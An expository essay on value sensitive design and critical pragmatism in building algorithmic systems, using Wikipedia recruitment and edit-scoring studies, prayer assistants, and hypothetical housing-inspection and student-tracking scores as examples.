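A conventional machine learning team chooses what to predict and then trains a model on past data. Zhu and colleagues wanted stakeholders to influence the work before that choice. They thought their method would best suit wicked problems such as recruitment, and they warned that it would take more time and effort.

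They tested it on WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia volunteers who look after articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. The number of WikiProjects had peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The researchers wanted to help the groups' organisers find new members.

For the first step, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. The organisers tended to want experienced editors, while Wikipedia as a whole badly needed to keep its newcomers. Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves. One wrote that the point was to help editors, "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". The researchers relied on earlier studies for what newcomers wanted, and did not survey them at this stage.

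The team then used a version of value dams and flows. They dropped full automation, which some organisers strongly opposed. Where people disagreed without strong objections, the researchers built several versions. They ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from more experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits), so that the second group would not crowd out the first. They also built four ways to match editors to projects, because organisers mostly looked for interest in the subject, but earlier research had found that newcomers with personal ties to a project's members also did well.

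One of the four compared the articles that a candidate and a current member had edited. If the candidate has edited *a* articles, the member has edited *b*, and they have *s* in common, their similarity is *s* / (√*a* × √*b*). For example, a candidate with 25 articles and a member with 100 who have 10 in common would score 10 / (5 × 10), or 0.2. Dividing by the square roots keeps people from scoring high just because they have edited many articles.

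Over six months, the researchers sent four batches of recommendations. After the first batch, organisers complained that some suggested editors had a record of vandalism, so the team added a filter. It also rewrote the explanations to say why a particular person might be useful, as organisers wanted, instead of summarising research findings. It temporarily withdrew two matching methods because organisers found the reasons behind them confusing.

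Sixteen organisers used the tool actively. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations.

| Matching method | What it ranks editors by | Average rating out of 5 | Share invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Category-based | Similarity between the editor's topics and the project's | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Messages to current members | 2.33 | 22% |
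| Co-edit-based | Overlap with the articles that members edit | 2.76 | 28% |

The simplest method did best in the organisers' ratings. But many organisers already believed that an interest in the subject was the best sign of a good recruit. The ratings therefore measure how well each method matched the organisers' idea of suitability, which was one side of the disagreement the researchers had set out to balance. The researchers had more success with beginners, whom organisers invited about as often as experienced newcomers (32 and 34 per cent).

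The effect of the invitations is harder to judge. Experienced newcomers whom an organiser invited made 19 per cent fewer edits to the project's articles in the week afterwards than in the week before, while similar editors who received nothing made 62 per cent fewer. Edits fell in both groups, but Zhu and colleagues describe the 43-point difference as a 43 per cent increase. Invited editors didn't edit less elsewhere on Wikipedia to compensate. Beginners who received an invitation did no better than those who received nothing.

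Organisers chose whom to invite and could read each candidate's editing history first. Zhu and colleagues recognise that organisers may therefore have picked the people who were most likely to stay. The researchers also sent some randomly selected editors a standard invitation or a thank-you note, and neither had a detectable effect. An organiser's personal message and later help may well make a difference, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the organiser's choice of editors.

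### Values around Wikipedia's edit scores

Some of the same researchers next studied an algorithm already in wide use. The Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES) estimates the quality of Wikipedia articles and individual edits. Volunteers and staff build its scores into other tools, including ones that help editors find vandalism. ORES went online in 2015 and covered 42 language editions by the time of the study. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people about it: editors, tool developers, outside researchers and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia.

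The interviewees broadly agreed on five values. They wanted the system to reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, leave final judgement to people, support different ways of working, encourage positive contact with diverse editors, and help people trust both the algorithms and one another. Smith and colleagues had expected the groups to emphasise different things and were surprised to find no obvious conflict between them.

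They did find tensions between the values themselves, which is plausible given Wikipedia's history. Tools that automatically undo bad edits save volunteers a lot of work, but earlier research found that well-meaning newcomers left in large numbers after such tools abruptly removed their first contributions. An editor who wants both less work and a warmer welcome for newcomers can find that a particular tool only reduces the work.

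The system's creator also wanted its scores to be permanently available so that researchers could repeat an analysis, and he hoped that "more people would start experimenting with quality control tools". Better quality control was not his main hope, so judging the system only by how much vandalism it caught would miss its purpose.

The creator was also one of the 16 interviewees and a co-author of the study. As sensible precautions, his colleagues kept him out of the analysis and posted a draft for the Wikipedia community to comment on. They struggled to recruit newcomers, which is a more serious limitation. Newcomers are the most likely to have a good edit removed because of a wrong score, so a wider sample might not have shown the same agreement as these interviewees did.

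### What machine learning adds

Machine learning programs derive rules from examples instead of relying on a programmer to write them, which leaves designers with fewer rules to inspect and other choices to examine. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, point out that bias can enter when people collect and label the data, and when they train, evaluate and use the model.

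Labels are the answers that a model learns to reproduce. To train a model to spot damaging edits, people have to mark past edits as damaging or harmless. If they treat clumsy English as damage, the model will learn to penalise people who write in a second language, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

The choice of what to predict can be contentious even before anyone labels data. Smith and colleagues describe an agreement between the county, city and public schools of St Paul, Minnesota, to use pupils' records to predict which children were at high risk of juvenile delinquency. The authorities hadn't involved residents, who objected, among other things, that the predictions might be biased against children of colour. Opponents called it the "Cradle to Prison" algorithm, and the authorities abandoned it. More accurate predictions would not have satisfied someone who thought schools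 shouldn't make such predictions at all.

Developers also have to choose a metric, the number they try to improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are damaging. One model flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 20 good edits. A second flags 24 and wrongly flags only 4 good edits. Each model makes 30 mistakes, so both are 97 per cent accurate. The first leaves readers with 10 damaging edits and the second with 26, but the first also puts five times as many good edits at risk. A team that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model, although the choice matters a good deal to newcomers and to the volunteers who clean up vandalism.

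A learning system can also change after release. If editors routinely removed whatever a model flagged and developers used those removals as new training labels, the model would learn from its own earlier predictions. Its mistakes could then become harder to find because the new data would appear to confirm them.

Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel, the philosopher who devised the values hierarchy, responded to these problems by extending value sensitive design to cover a system's whole life. Designers keep monitoring the system after release and redesign it if it stops serving the values they intended. They also distinguish values that a system should promote from those it must at least respect. On Wikipedia, an edit-scoring tool might promote accurate articles while respecting newcomers' right to a fair hearing. According to *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026),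 Umbrello and van de Poel worry that people don't clearly understand how these systems acquire knowledge, so designers must pay attention to the values the systems take in as they learn.

This is sound advice, but it shifts work from researchers to the system's owner. A research team can interview stakeholders and leave when its grant ends. Zhu and colleagues' project lasted nine months. Monitoring for years requires an owner willing to pay for it and to change the system when the results are bad.

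### A map of trade-offs

Yurrita and colleagues wanted to help people who assess algorithmic systems notice values that a check for bias would miss. They collected principles from documents on AI ethics by governments, companies and civil society groups, and arranged them in a circle, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who had done the same with ten basic human values. Neighbouring values share a motive, while opposite values tend to conflict. For example, privacy is next to security because both protect sensitive information. It is across from explainability because explaining how a system works can mean revealing data.

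The assessors break each value into criteria, and each criterion into things they can check. Some of these are numbers, such as the rate of false positives, and others are working practices or signs a user can see. Yurrita and colleagues also match ways of presenting the results to different audiences, so that people without technical training can take part in the discussion. They work through an example about life insurance applications.

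An insurer that had tested its model only for equal error rates could use the circle to see that it hadn't considered whether applicants can contest a refusal. The positions on the circle are generalisations, though. Privacy and explainability conflict if an explanation exposes other customers' records, but not if it only shows an applicant which of their own answers led to a refusal. Assessors would still need to check whether a tension exists in their particular case. If it does, the circle doesn't show which value should prevail, and Yurrita and colleagues leave that to negotiation among the stakeholders.

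### Language models and prayer

Kwon and colleagues applied value sensitive design to religious practice, where efficiency matters little. Many Christians in South Korea already use Chowon, a service that answers religious concerns with Bible verses and AI-generated interpretations. The researchers asked eight Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks, and interviewed them before and after. From this they identified four values: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community.

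Kwon and colleagues then designed four imaginary prayer assistants that might be built on large language models, and showed storyboards of them to 21 Korean Christians. Participants cared most about authenticity, meaning a genuine connection with God. Many felt that AI's presence alone weakened it, especially when the assistant guided the prayer too much. The researchers conclude that designers should let people decide what part the AI plays and treat leaving AI out as a legitimate design choice.

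The researchers also declined to settle disagreements by counting how many participants held each view. One participant found that typing out a prayer encouraged reflection and another found it tedious, and the researchers held that a majority for either view would not make the other wrong. This works for a prayer aid, which each person can use or ignore, but it would not work for a benefits office or a court, which needs one rule for everybody. The participants were also reacting to storyboards, and people sometimes feel differently about a product after using it for a month.

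### How far projects get

Kwon and colleagues cite a review by Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann that covered more than 200 papers using value sensitive design. This count is a poor measure of how often the method changes a system, because researchers can publish after completing only one or two of its three kinds of investigation.

In *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, Chen and Zhu (2018) applied value sensitive design to different extents in two learning analytics projects. Learning analytics uses data about students to support teaching and study. In one project, they carried out only a conceptual investigation of an existing tool and listed trade-offs for its developers to consider in later versions. In the other, they applied the method more fully to a design.

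Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, carried out conceptual and empirical investigations of the systems that recommend restaurants and other local services on Chinese shopping platforms. They interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. The practitioners described steps they had taken to protect privacy and earn trust, but the users considered these insufficient. The two groups also had different ideas of fairness. The researchers suggested ways to reduce these tensions.

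Researchers' own incentives may be part of the problem. Kwon and colleagues cite a review by Showkat and others of research on algorithms for homelessness services. Showkat and others found that academic values such as novelty and performance dominated even work meant to help homeless people, and that researchers often overlooked privacy violations and the risk of perpetuating homelessness.

Outcomes are harder to measure than opinions, and measuring them requires a working system. The UrbanSim team asked residents what they thought of its indicators, and Kwon and colleagues asked for reactions to storyboards. Zhu and colleagues released their software and counted the edits people made afterwards, which is much stronger evidence. But edits measure what organisers wanted. The evidence that newcomers gained help and mentors from joining a project, as they were supposed to, came from a handful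 of messages, and one invited beginner wrote back to apologise for not being able to find the project's page.

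## What critical pragmatism tells practitioners to do

Critical pragmatism is mainly advice for when stakeholders meet and disagree, whereas a designer can carry out most of value sensitive design without the stakeholders meeting. Forester based critical pragmatism partly on 18 months of observation in a big-city planning department. In *Planning for Possibilities Through Critical Pragmatism* (Forester, Pappalardo and Westin, 2026), he recalls that he had studied engineering and knew that many social problems were political and couldn't be reduced to technical questions. He had also been a teaching assistant to Rittel and Webber soon after they published their essay on wicked problems.

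Suppose a city has 10,000 rented buildings and enough inspectors to visit 1,000 a year. The housing department asks its data scientists to score the buildings so that inspectors know which to visit first. Tenants' groups want the city to find dangerous flats, landlords don't want the city to label them negligent, and inspectors don't want to waste time on buildings with no problems.

### Reflection-in-action

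Forester built on the work of Donald Schön, whose 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner* examines how professionals such as architects and planners handle cases their training doesn't cover. Schön called their method reflection-in-action. As Gosciak and colleagues describe it, the practitioner tests one way of framing the problem and watches for difficulties. The practitioner then uses the situation's response, which Schön called "backtalk", to revise the framing and try again.

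The housing team might first frame its task as predicting complaints, because the city has years of complaint records. As a test, inspectors visit 100 buildings with high scores and 100 with low scores. They find serious hazards in 30 of the first group and 24 of the second. If complaints were a good guide to danger, these figures would be much further apart. The team concludes that its score mostly predicts who complains, and reframes the task as predicting what an inspector would find. It now needs inspection records from buildings that nobody has complained about, so the new framing changes which data the city collects as well as the model.

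*Pragmatism and Design Thinking* (Dalsgaard, 2014) explains that designers work out the problem and the solution together, and keep or discard their theories depending on how well those theories help. The test visits helped the housing team do this by showing that it had been working on the wrong problem, a mistake that no amount of extra accuracy would have fixed.

A practitioner builds up what Schön called a repertoire of past cases. Someone who has worked on the housing score may later look at a hospital's records and suspect that the people who ask for help aren't always those who need it most.

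The method depends heavily on the choice of test. If the team had checked its score only against the following year's complaints, the results would probably have looked excellent, and the team would have had no reason to reframe anything.

### From reflection to deliberation

In the mid-1980s Forester spent a sabbatical at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, largely to work with Schön. He watched Schön take a class through a World Bank consultation and noticed that Schön did much more than his own theory described. Forester still considers the idea of reflection-in-action "often right, but not quite right enough". He thinks it leaves out how groups form, how people come to think of themselves as "we", and how a professional's work connects with political agendas.

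Giusy Pappalardo, one of Forester's co-authors, points out that Schön also studied learning in organisations, with Chris Argyris. She expects that Forester would still find that work too focused on individuals and not political enough.

The housing team shows what can go wrong when professionals reflect by themselves. It used 200 visits to learn that people who fear eviction don't complain, which a tenants' organiser could have explained on the first day. The team also chose the new framing alone. Landlords might say that the city should look for hazards an owner knows about and has failed to repair, while tenants might want it to count damp and cold. Test visits can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the inspections are for.

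Forester therefore described a deliberative practitioner, who learns while acting with other people, including people who oppose one another. He took much of this from Larry Susskind's work on how mediators in public disputes could help people with little or no trust in one another reach agreements that neither side had thought of at the start. Both the professional and the people in the dispute learn during this process.

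### How speech can fail

When people learn from what others tell them, anyone who can distort the conversation has power over what they learn. Forester analysed this power using the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on whom the UrbanSim team also drew. In ordinary conversation, people expect a speaker to make sense, to mean what they say, to have the authority they claim and to get the facts right. Forester added that when a speaker seems to meet these expectations, listeners tend to give their attention, trust, consent and belief in return, even if the speaker hasn't earned them.

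Here is how each expectation might fail at a public meeting about the housing score:

| Expectation | What listeners give | How it might fail | A useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Attention | A data scientist describes the score in statistical jargon, and tenants stop asking about it | "What would this mean for my building?" |
| Sincerity | Trust | A manager calls the score a trial after signing a five-year contract | "What has the city already agreed to?" |
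| Legitimacy | Consent | A consultant says that only professionals can judge the score | "Why should that be your decision?" |
| Truth | Belief | A landlord says that inspections always push up rents | "Where does that come from?" |

The data scientist in the first row may not intend to mislead anyone. Forester asked planners to examine their own speech, including whether they discourage people from acting by implying "leave it to me".

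Practitioners can use these expectations to notice problems, but Forester doesn't suppose that a real meeting will satisfy them all. He complains that many planning scholars mistake Habermas's "ideal speech situation", an imagined discussion in which no one is arbitrarily excluded, for a practical goal. Forester reads it as a device for spotting exclusions by race, gender or class.

A speaker can also mislead people without saying anything false, by steering their attention from one thing to another. Forester learned from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire to respond with questions, such as Freire's "Who owns the land?" At the housing meeting, someone might ask who owns the most dangerous buildings. If four companies own a third of them, the city could investigate those companies directly. A score for each building would make that option hard to see. Freire called it violence to prevent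 others from inquiring, an idea that appears in most of Forester's work.

*Planning in the Face of Power* (Forester, 1982) describes five perspectives that planners can take, each with its own approach to information, and proposes a "progressive" form of planning. A progressive planner expects misinformation and acts early enough to counteract it.

### Matching the response to the distortion

Planners can't correct every distortion, and some aren't anybody's fault. In *Theory for Practice* (Forester, 1999), a paper for doctoral students, Forester summarised a scheme from the 1989 book. The scheme sorts distortions by whether people could have avoided them and whether they come from the structure of institutions and the economy. The four combinations call for different responses.

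Some limits are unavoidable and not structural. Nobody at the housing meeting can see the wiring behind every wall, and the meeting has to end at nine. The economist Herbert Simon studied such limits and recommended "satisficing", which means accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The data scientist can give a rough estimate, say how uncertain it is, and move on.

Other limits are unavoidable but come from how organizations are structured. A large city has to divide its work among departments, so the fire service may have records of electrical fires that the housing department never sees. Forester associates this problem with Max Weber, the sociologist of bureaucracy. The answer is to build contacts across departments, which the data scientist might start doing by phoning someone at the fire service.

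People can also distort information when they don't have to, for reasons particular to the occasion. A landlord who could finish repairs in three months might tell the meeting that they will take a year. A planner who satisfices will fall for this bluff. Forester advises negotiating well instead, so the planner could ask to see the builder's schedule before agreeing to a deadline.

The remaining distortions are avoidable and structural. Tenants on monthly leases may keep quiet whenever the landlord's agent is in the room, and the landlords' association may exaggerate repair costs whenever the city proposes a new rule. A planner can predict these distortions because they follow from who depends on whom and who stands to pay. Forester compares this to shopping in a bazaar, where buyers know that the opening price is a signal, not a realistic price. The housing team could talk to tenants separately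 before the meeting and compare the association's figures with the costs of past repairs.

Practitioners can find it hard to tell which kind of distortion they are facing. Suppose a property company says its software can't export maintenance records. This might be a real technical limit, a result of how the company divides its work, a single manager's bluff, or a tactic that every large landlord uses. If a data scientist accepts the claim too readily, the company may get away with hiding the records, but an accusation would insult an honest manager. A better response would be to offer to do the export and see whether the company raises another objection.

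### Five features

Forester used the phrase "critical pragmatism" in the subtitle of a 1993 book and came to prefer it to "communicative planning", as other scholars often called his work. He thought "communicative planning" was an uninformative label, since everyone communicates, and that it hid questions of power. His approach is pragmatic because it deals with planners' problems in getting things done, and critical because it examines what they get done and for whom.

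Gosciak and colleagues list five features of the approach:

1. It considers how people reach a decision as well as what results from it.
2. It values different forms of knowledge, and so encourages careful listening. It also considers how power affects people's relationships and whose knowledge they accept.
3. It is concerned with the ways people communicate and deliberate.
4. It offers lessons in designing a process and solving problems creatively.
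5. It moves from sceptical criticism to imagining what people could do instead.

The second feature would lead the housing team to treat a tenant's account of which walls are wet in winter as evidence, alongside a surveyor's report. The fifth feature separates Forester from critics who only want to expose injustice. In *Dealing with Differences*, his 2009 book on public disputes, he contrasts complaint, which can identify what is wrong, with critical analysis, which also shows how a particular injustice came about and what people might do to change it.

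### What this means for a team building an algorithm

Gosciak and colleagues turn critical pragmatism into four recommendations for data scientists and engineers. They expect these to help most when people are at least somewhat committed to a fairer algorithm but disagree about how to achieve it.

Gosciak and colleagues recommend reflection-in-action first, and it is the easiest to adopt because an individual can do it without anyone's permission. Before training a model, for example, a data scientist could write two sentences about the problem it should solve and one about what result would show they were wrong. The team would reread the note after each test. Gosciak and colleagues compare reflection-in-action to improvisation, but they don't want people to give up mathematics. A data scientist can still calculate how often the housing score is wrong in each neighbourhood and investigate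 large differences, without treating a small difference as proof of fairness.

Practising deliberation through public meetings takes more organisation. Gosciak and colleagues want meetings throughout the design process, including when the team is still deciding what the problem is. There could be one meeting or hundreds, large or small, but they shouldn't be one-sided presentations. They follow Forester's advice to run meetings as discussions instead of debates and to encourage informal rituals that build trust, perhaps a meal beforehand.

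Much of this is office work for the housing team, such as booking a room, choosing a time and writing an agenda. Forester treats these tasks as political and ethical judgements. A meeting at two o'clock on a Tuesday will suit the landlords' lawyers better than tenants who work during the day. If the agenda begins with a demonstration of the finished score, people can't easily question whether the city should use a score at all.

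In his 1999 paper, Forester considers how much say people have alongside how skilfully planners negotiate. People become resentful and cynical if many of them speak but they reach few agreements, but if skilled negotiators settle matters among a few people, those left out have little reason to trust the result. The housing team therefore needs to invite a wide range of people and bring something it is prepared to change.

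Listening critically means paying attention to what people leave out and questioning phrases such as "trust me" or "as a professional". This can easily turn into suspicion of everybody, a danger that Forester's paper shows. Suppose a landlord says that the score threatens a family's good name. A planner who believes a bluff is open to manipulation, but dismissing a sincere concern will anger the landlord and damage the relationship. If the landlord is bluffing and the planner suspects it, they will probably just haggle. They can explore the problem together only if the landlord is sincere and the planner takes the concern seriously. The planner could ask, "What would protect your name?" A sincere landlord will probably have an answer, while one who is bluffing may struggle to invent one.

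The answers can lead to a settlement that nobody proposed at the start. Perhaps the landlord mainly fears that the city will publish the score, tenants fear that a visit will reveal who complained, and the data scientists lack records from buildings without complaints. The city could keep scores private until an inspector has confirmed a hazard, and choose 200 of its 1,000 yearly visits at random. Landlords could then no longer assume that a visit means somebody complained, and the data scientists would get the records they need. But some random visits will find nothing, so the inspectors would also have to agree to the plan.

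Forester calls such results working agreements, and he has little interest in consensus. He studied how mediators work, and in his view the people in conflict have to make the agreements themselves, because "mediators don't make agreements any more than midwives make babies". In a 1987 article, he found that city planners often negotiate for their own department while also mediating between other groups, although many people thought one person couldn't do both. Planning staff can also split these roles. At the housing meeting, one person could argue for what the inspectors need while a colleague runs the discussion.

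### Practice stories

The last recommendation is to share practice stories, which are long, lightly edited, first-hand accounts of how a practitioner handled a case. Forester began collecting them after he used a grant for improving undergraduate teaching to bring former students' experiences into the classroom. Some students told him they could finally explain to their mothers what planners do.

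An interviewer gets a practice story by asking "how" instead of "why". "Why did you use complaint data?" invites a justification, while "How did you handle the meeting where the organiser objected?" is more likely to bring out what the person said, what worried them and what they would do differently. Value sensitive designers ask stakeholders "Why?" to find the values behind a preference, but Forester wants to learn what practitioners did.

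Forester's best-known collaboration of this kind was with Norman Krumholz, who directed city planning in Cleveland from 1969 to 1979 under three very different mayors. Krumholz and his staff tried to provide "more choices for those who had few". They opposed private control of a lakeside beach, helped neighbourhood organisations from inside city hall and worked with the press to inform the public. Forester concluded that planners need both sound technical analysis and political skill, because good analysis has little effect if nobody outside the office hears about it. The planners did not always succeed, and Forester valued accounts of their mistakes as well as their successes.

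A data science team could record one such interview a month and discuss it over lunch. The team would learn things that technical documentation usually leaves out, such as who was angry and what calmed them down. People tend to remember their own decisions as wiser than they were, and Forester says he takes planners' accounts seriously but not uncritically. So the team could also ask the tenants' organiser and a landlord to describe the same meeting, then compare the three accounts.

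### Other approaches with the same name

Other scholars use "critical pragmatism" for ideas that overlap with Forester's but have different origins. Alison Kadlec's 2007 book *Dewey's Critical Pragmatism* defends John Dewey against the charge that he ignored power. A review, *On Dewey, Habermas and Deliberative Democracy* (Caspary, 2008), reports that Kadlec finds sharp criticism of class privilege and the press in Dewey's work, although much of the direct evidence comes from lesser-known articles. Kadlec also thinks existing power relations are less stable than many critics believe, which leaves room for public forums where disadvantaged people can take part effectively.

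Kadlec rejects consensus as a goal because it creates pressure for manipulated agreement and favours skilled speakers. This is close to Forester's preference for working agreements, but Kadlec sets Dewey against Habermas, while Forester uses both. Caspary admires Kadlec's book but thinks it is not critical enough of Dewey, because he never produced a systematic theory of political economy or a strategy for change on the scale of the power he described. *Dewey on Devices* (Anderson, 2021) applies a critical pragmatism based on Dewey to educational technology.

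Werner Ulrich came to the term "critical pragmatism" through systems thinking. In the 1980s he developed critical systems heuristics, which Ulrich and Reynolds describe in *Critical Systems Heuristics* as a framework for reflective professional practice. Its main tool is boundary critique, which examines what people include in a problem and what they leave out. Ulrich (2022) explains that these boundaries are partial in two senses: they take in only some of what people could consider, and they serve some people better than others. If the housing team measured success only by repairs, it would leave out tenants who had to move because of the building work. Ulrich's method would help the team notice this. Forester offers more guidance on what to do next, when the landlords refuse to discuss it.

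### Sociotechnical pragmatism

In *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024), David Watson, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi defend what they call sociotechnical pragmatism. They place it between a "dogmatic" faith that better technology will solve society's problems and a "sceptical" focus on the harm that technology does. Their advice has five parts:

- State the problem and the goals clearly.
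- Compare an algorithm with the realistic alternatives.
- Accept that goals can conflict.
- Encourage beneficial uses while reducing the risks.
- Follow regular, transparent procedures.

Comparing the housing score with the alternatives is useful because a city without a score still has to decide where to send inspectors. If it responds only to complaints, it neglects tenants who are afraid to complain, and a flawed score could be an improvement.

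To explain conflicts between goals, Watson and colleagues use the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. Suppose model A would find 300 dangerous buildings a year, but its detection rate is 20 percentage points lower in the poorer half of the city. Model B would find 280 with a gap of 5 points, and model C would find 260 with a gap of 10. Model B is better than model C in both respects, so the city can discard C. To choose between A and B, it must decide whether finding 20 more dangerous buildings a year is worth a gap 15 points wider. Watson and colleagues hold that no general rule can settle this.

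Critical pragmatists could use the same calculation, because it shows what people are choosing between. The two approaches differ more over how people then choose. Watson and colleagues recognise that AI can change power relations, and they support independent audits and giving stakeholders a voice. But they rely on "informed, rational, and honest discourse" and give little guidance for discussions in which some people are better informed than others or have reasons not to be honest. At the housing meeting, the landlords' association could pay a consultant to argue for whichever model suited it, and the tenants probably couldn't. A planner following Forester would expect this and help the tenants find their own analyst before the meeting.

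## What gives a stakeholder's value its authority

Value sensitive designers and critical pragmatists both ask people what matters to them, but they disagree about why the answers should bind anyone. A university might use software to score its 1,000 students each week by how likely they are to drop out, based on when they tap their cards at the library, lecture halls and canteen. An adviser would phone anyone with a high score. If 800 students said in a survey that they didn't mind and 200 said the scoring invaded their privacy, the university still wouldn't know whether it ought to track students.

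### From "valued" to "valuable"

Manders-Huits (2011), in *What Values in Design?*, made this gap one of five objections to VSD. The argument runs as follows:

1. Interviews and surveys show what stakeholders value.
2. People can value things they shouldn't, and fail to value things they should.
3. To choose a design, a team has to decide which values should count.
4. So the team needs something besides its interviews and surveys, namely an explicit ethical theory.

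VSD's developers, Friedman and colleagues, wrote in their 2006 chapter that "is" does not imply "ought", and they called the mistake of thinking otherwise the naturalistic fallacy. But they also wrote that values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings" in a culture. Manders-Huits regards this as a sociologist's account, which covers what people value but not whether they are right to value it.

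Manders-Huits also doubts that surveys always achieve even the first step. In one study of web users, 67 per cent feared for their security and 49 per cent for their privacy. The researchers had not defined either term, so it is hard to tell whether the users feared the same things, or what the difference between the two figures means. Similarly, an online system advises patients with aneurysms but doesn't show how it reaches its advice. If patients say it threatens their autonomy, they may be right, or they may have misunderstood the system. They may also change their minds after using it. Manders-Huits therefore wants designers to replace the survey with deliberation, as a critical pragmatist would, but thinks they would still need an ethical theory.

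The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they don't fully justify the fourth. The university does need a moral premise, such as "don't distress people without a good reason", which would make the survey relevant because it shows who is distressed. The university could take such premises from the law or its own public commitments without adopting a theory. But if two premises conflicted, for example because tracking distressed students but also kept 30 of them from dropping out, the university would need a reason to put one premise first, and a theory might supply it.

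### Choosing a theory

In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) accept Manders-Huits's argument and ask what kind of theory would help. A very general principle, such as producing the most happiness, is too vague to settle whether an adviser may look at canteen records. Designers who instead compared the case with earlier ones on which people agree would still need a principle to know which similarities matter.

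Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer principles between these extremes, such as respect for autonomy. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on such principles. The design team then makes the principle specific by stating who may do what, to whom and when. The university might decide that advisers may use records of a student's movements only with consent or when the student is in danger. Such a rule holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation.

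Jacobs and Huldtgren suggest three candidates for a moral theory and let designers choose among them. The candidates include the principles used in medical ethics and the capability approach, which considers what people are actually able to do and be. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the objection that people specify and rank such principles differently. This is a serious problem, because designers wanted a theory largely to help them rank values. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a 2021 review, notes that authors who argue that designers need a moral theory don't advance a particular one themselves.

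Other researchers have committed to a specific ethical theory. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) adopts the capability approach. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) describes how van Wynsberghe used care ethics to design healthcare robots, with attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as the basic values.

Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI and found only two that took their values from an explicit ethical theory. In their view, the only practical effect of using a theory was to replace VSD's list of values with a different, ranked list. The ranking is useful because VSD doesn't provide one, but designers still have to justify their choice of theory to stakeholders who may not share it.

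### How VSD's developers answer

VSD's developers can reply that they never treated all values alike. The 2006 chapter emphasises moral values, which it connects with fairness, justice, welfare and virtue. It uses an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a system that catches false claims for unemployment benefit by asking many personal questions. People might find the system easy to use but still object that it invades their privacy.

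This emphasis helps designers set aside mere preferences. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* (2020) goes further and recommends starting each project by investigating which values are moral, because moral values override the rest. Cost and user satisfaction would then matter only as factors in a trade-off. But this sorting would not resolve the university's problem, because the privacy of some students conflicts with the welfare of others, and both are moral values.

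Besides the survey, designers can draw on VSD's list of 13 values. It defines privacy as a claim, entitlement or right to determine what information about oneself others receive. Because privacy is on the list, the university's designers would have to consider it even if no student had mentioned it. The list draws on moral philosophy about both duties and consequences, but it doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict.

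The most controversial reply is that some values are universal, though people express them differently. Friedman and colleagues give the example of Inuit families, who lived in igloos without separate rooms but had conventions that protected some privacy. A value looks more universal when researchers describe it abstractly than when they describe it concretely. Friedman and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, based on psychology and anthropology.

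The empirical claim that some values are universal can't close the gap Manders-Huits identified between what people value and what they should value. Jacobs and Huldtgren point out that even if everyone holds a value, it doesn't follow that they should. Agreement between very different societies is some evidence for a value, because it is hard to explain by local prejudice, but many societies also agreed for centuries that women should obey men. Manders-Huits observes that every culture could endorse human dignity, and that one might take it as a reason to treat people equally while another used it in ways that oppressed them. A value that can be used in both ways gives a designer little guidance.

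In 2012 Alan Borning, one of VSD's developers, and Michael Muller argued that VSD should soften its claims, which they thought were too strong and discouraged people from adopting it. They asked researchers to put lists of values in context, give participants more of a voice in publications and be open about their own views. As Jacobs and Huldtgren report, Borning and Muller worried that researchers who wrote in a "disembodied voice" claimed more authority and impartiality than they had. This criticism applies to the university too. If the university writes in its report that "privacy requires an opt-out", readers should be able to find out whether students, the software team or a philosopher decided that.

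VSD can work without claiming that some values are universal. The university's students may have good reasons to want privacy whether or not people elsewhere want it. VSD's developers have also retreated from the claim. According to Cociancig and Heuer, the developers were vaguely open to universal values in 2003 and certain of some by 2006, but in 2019 they declined to give a definitive answer.

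*Value sensitive design as a formative framework* (Hendry, Friedman and Ballard, 2021) describes VSD as a "formative" framework, one that guides designers without being a fixed theory or procedure. For example, it requires designers to address the interests of both direct and indirect stakeholders but lets them choose their methods. The framework can also change with experience. Discussion of systemic racism in the United States has led its developers to consider stakeholders' identities as well as their roles.

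VSD requires designers to address indirect stakeholders' interests. This requirement is a moral commitment that does not rest on survey results, so VSD is less neutral than its critics sometimes suggest. Hendry and colleagues compare the framework to a compass that gives designers a reliable direction in unfamiliar territory. Such direction helps a team that has forgotten about privacy, but it does not help a team choose between privacy and student welfare.

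Some designers in the same tradition fully accept Manders-Huits's second step. *What is Design for Values?*, from Delft Design for Values, aims at moral acceptability as well as social acceptance, so it includes critically examining stakeholders' values.

### Values as hypotheses

Pragmatists also accept that wanting something doesn't make it right. But Dewey would have tested a judgement by whether acting on it resolved the problem, rather than by consulting an ethical theory. Van de Poel and Kudina explain in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022) that general values such as privacy and justice come from earlier inquiries of this kind, and that people bring them to a new situation as hypotheses.

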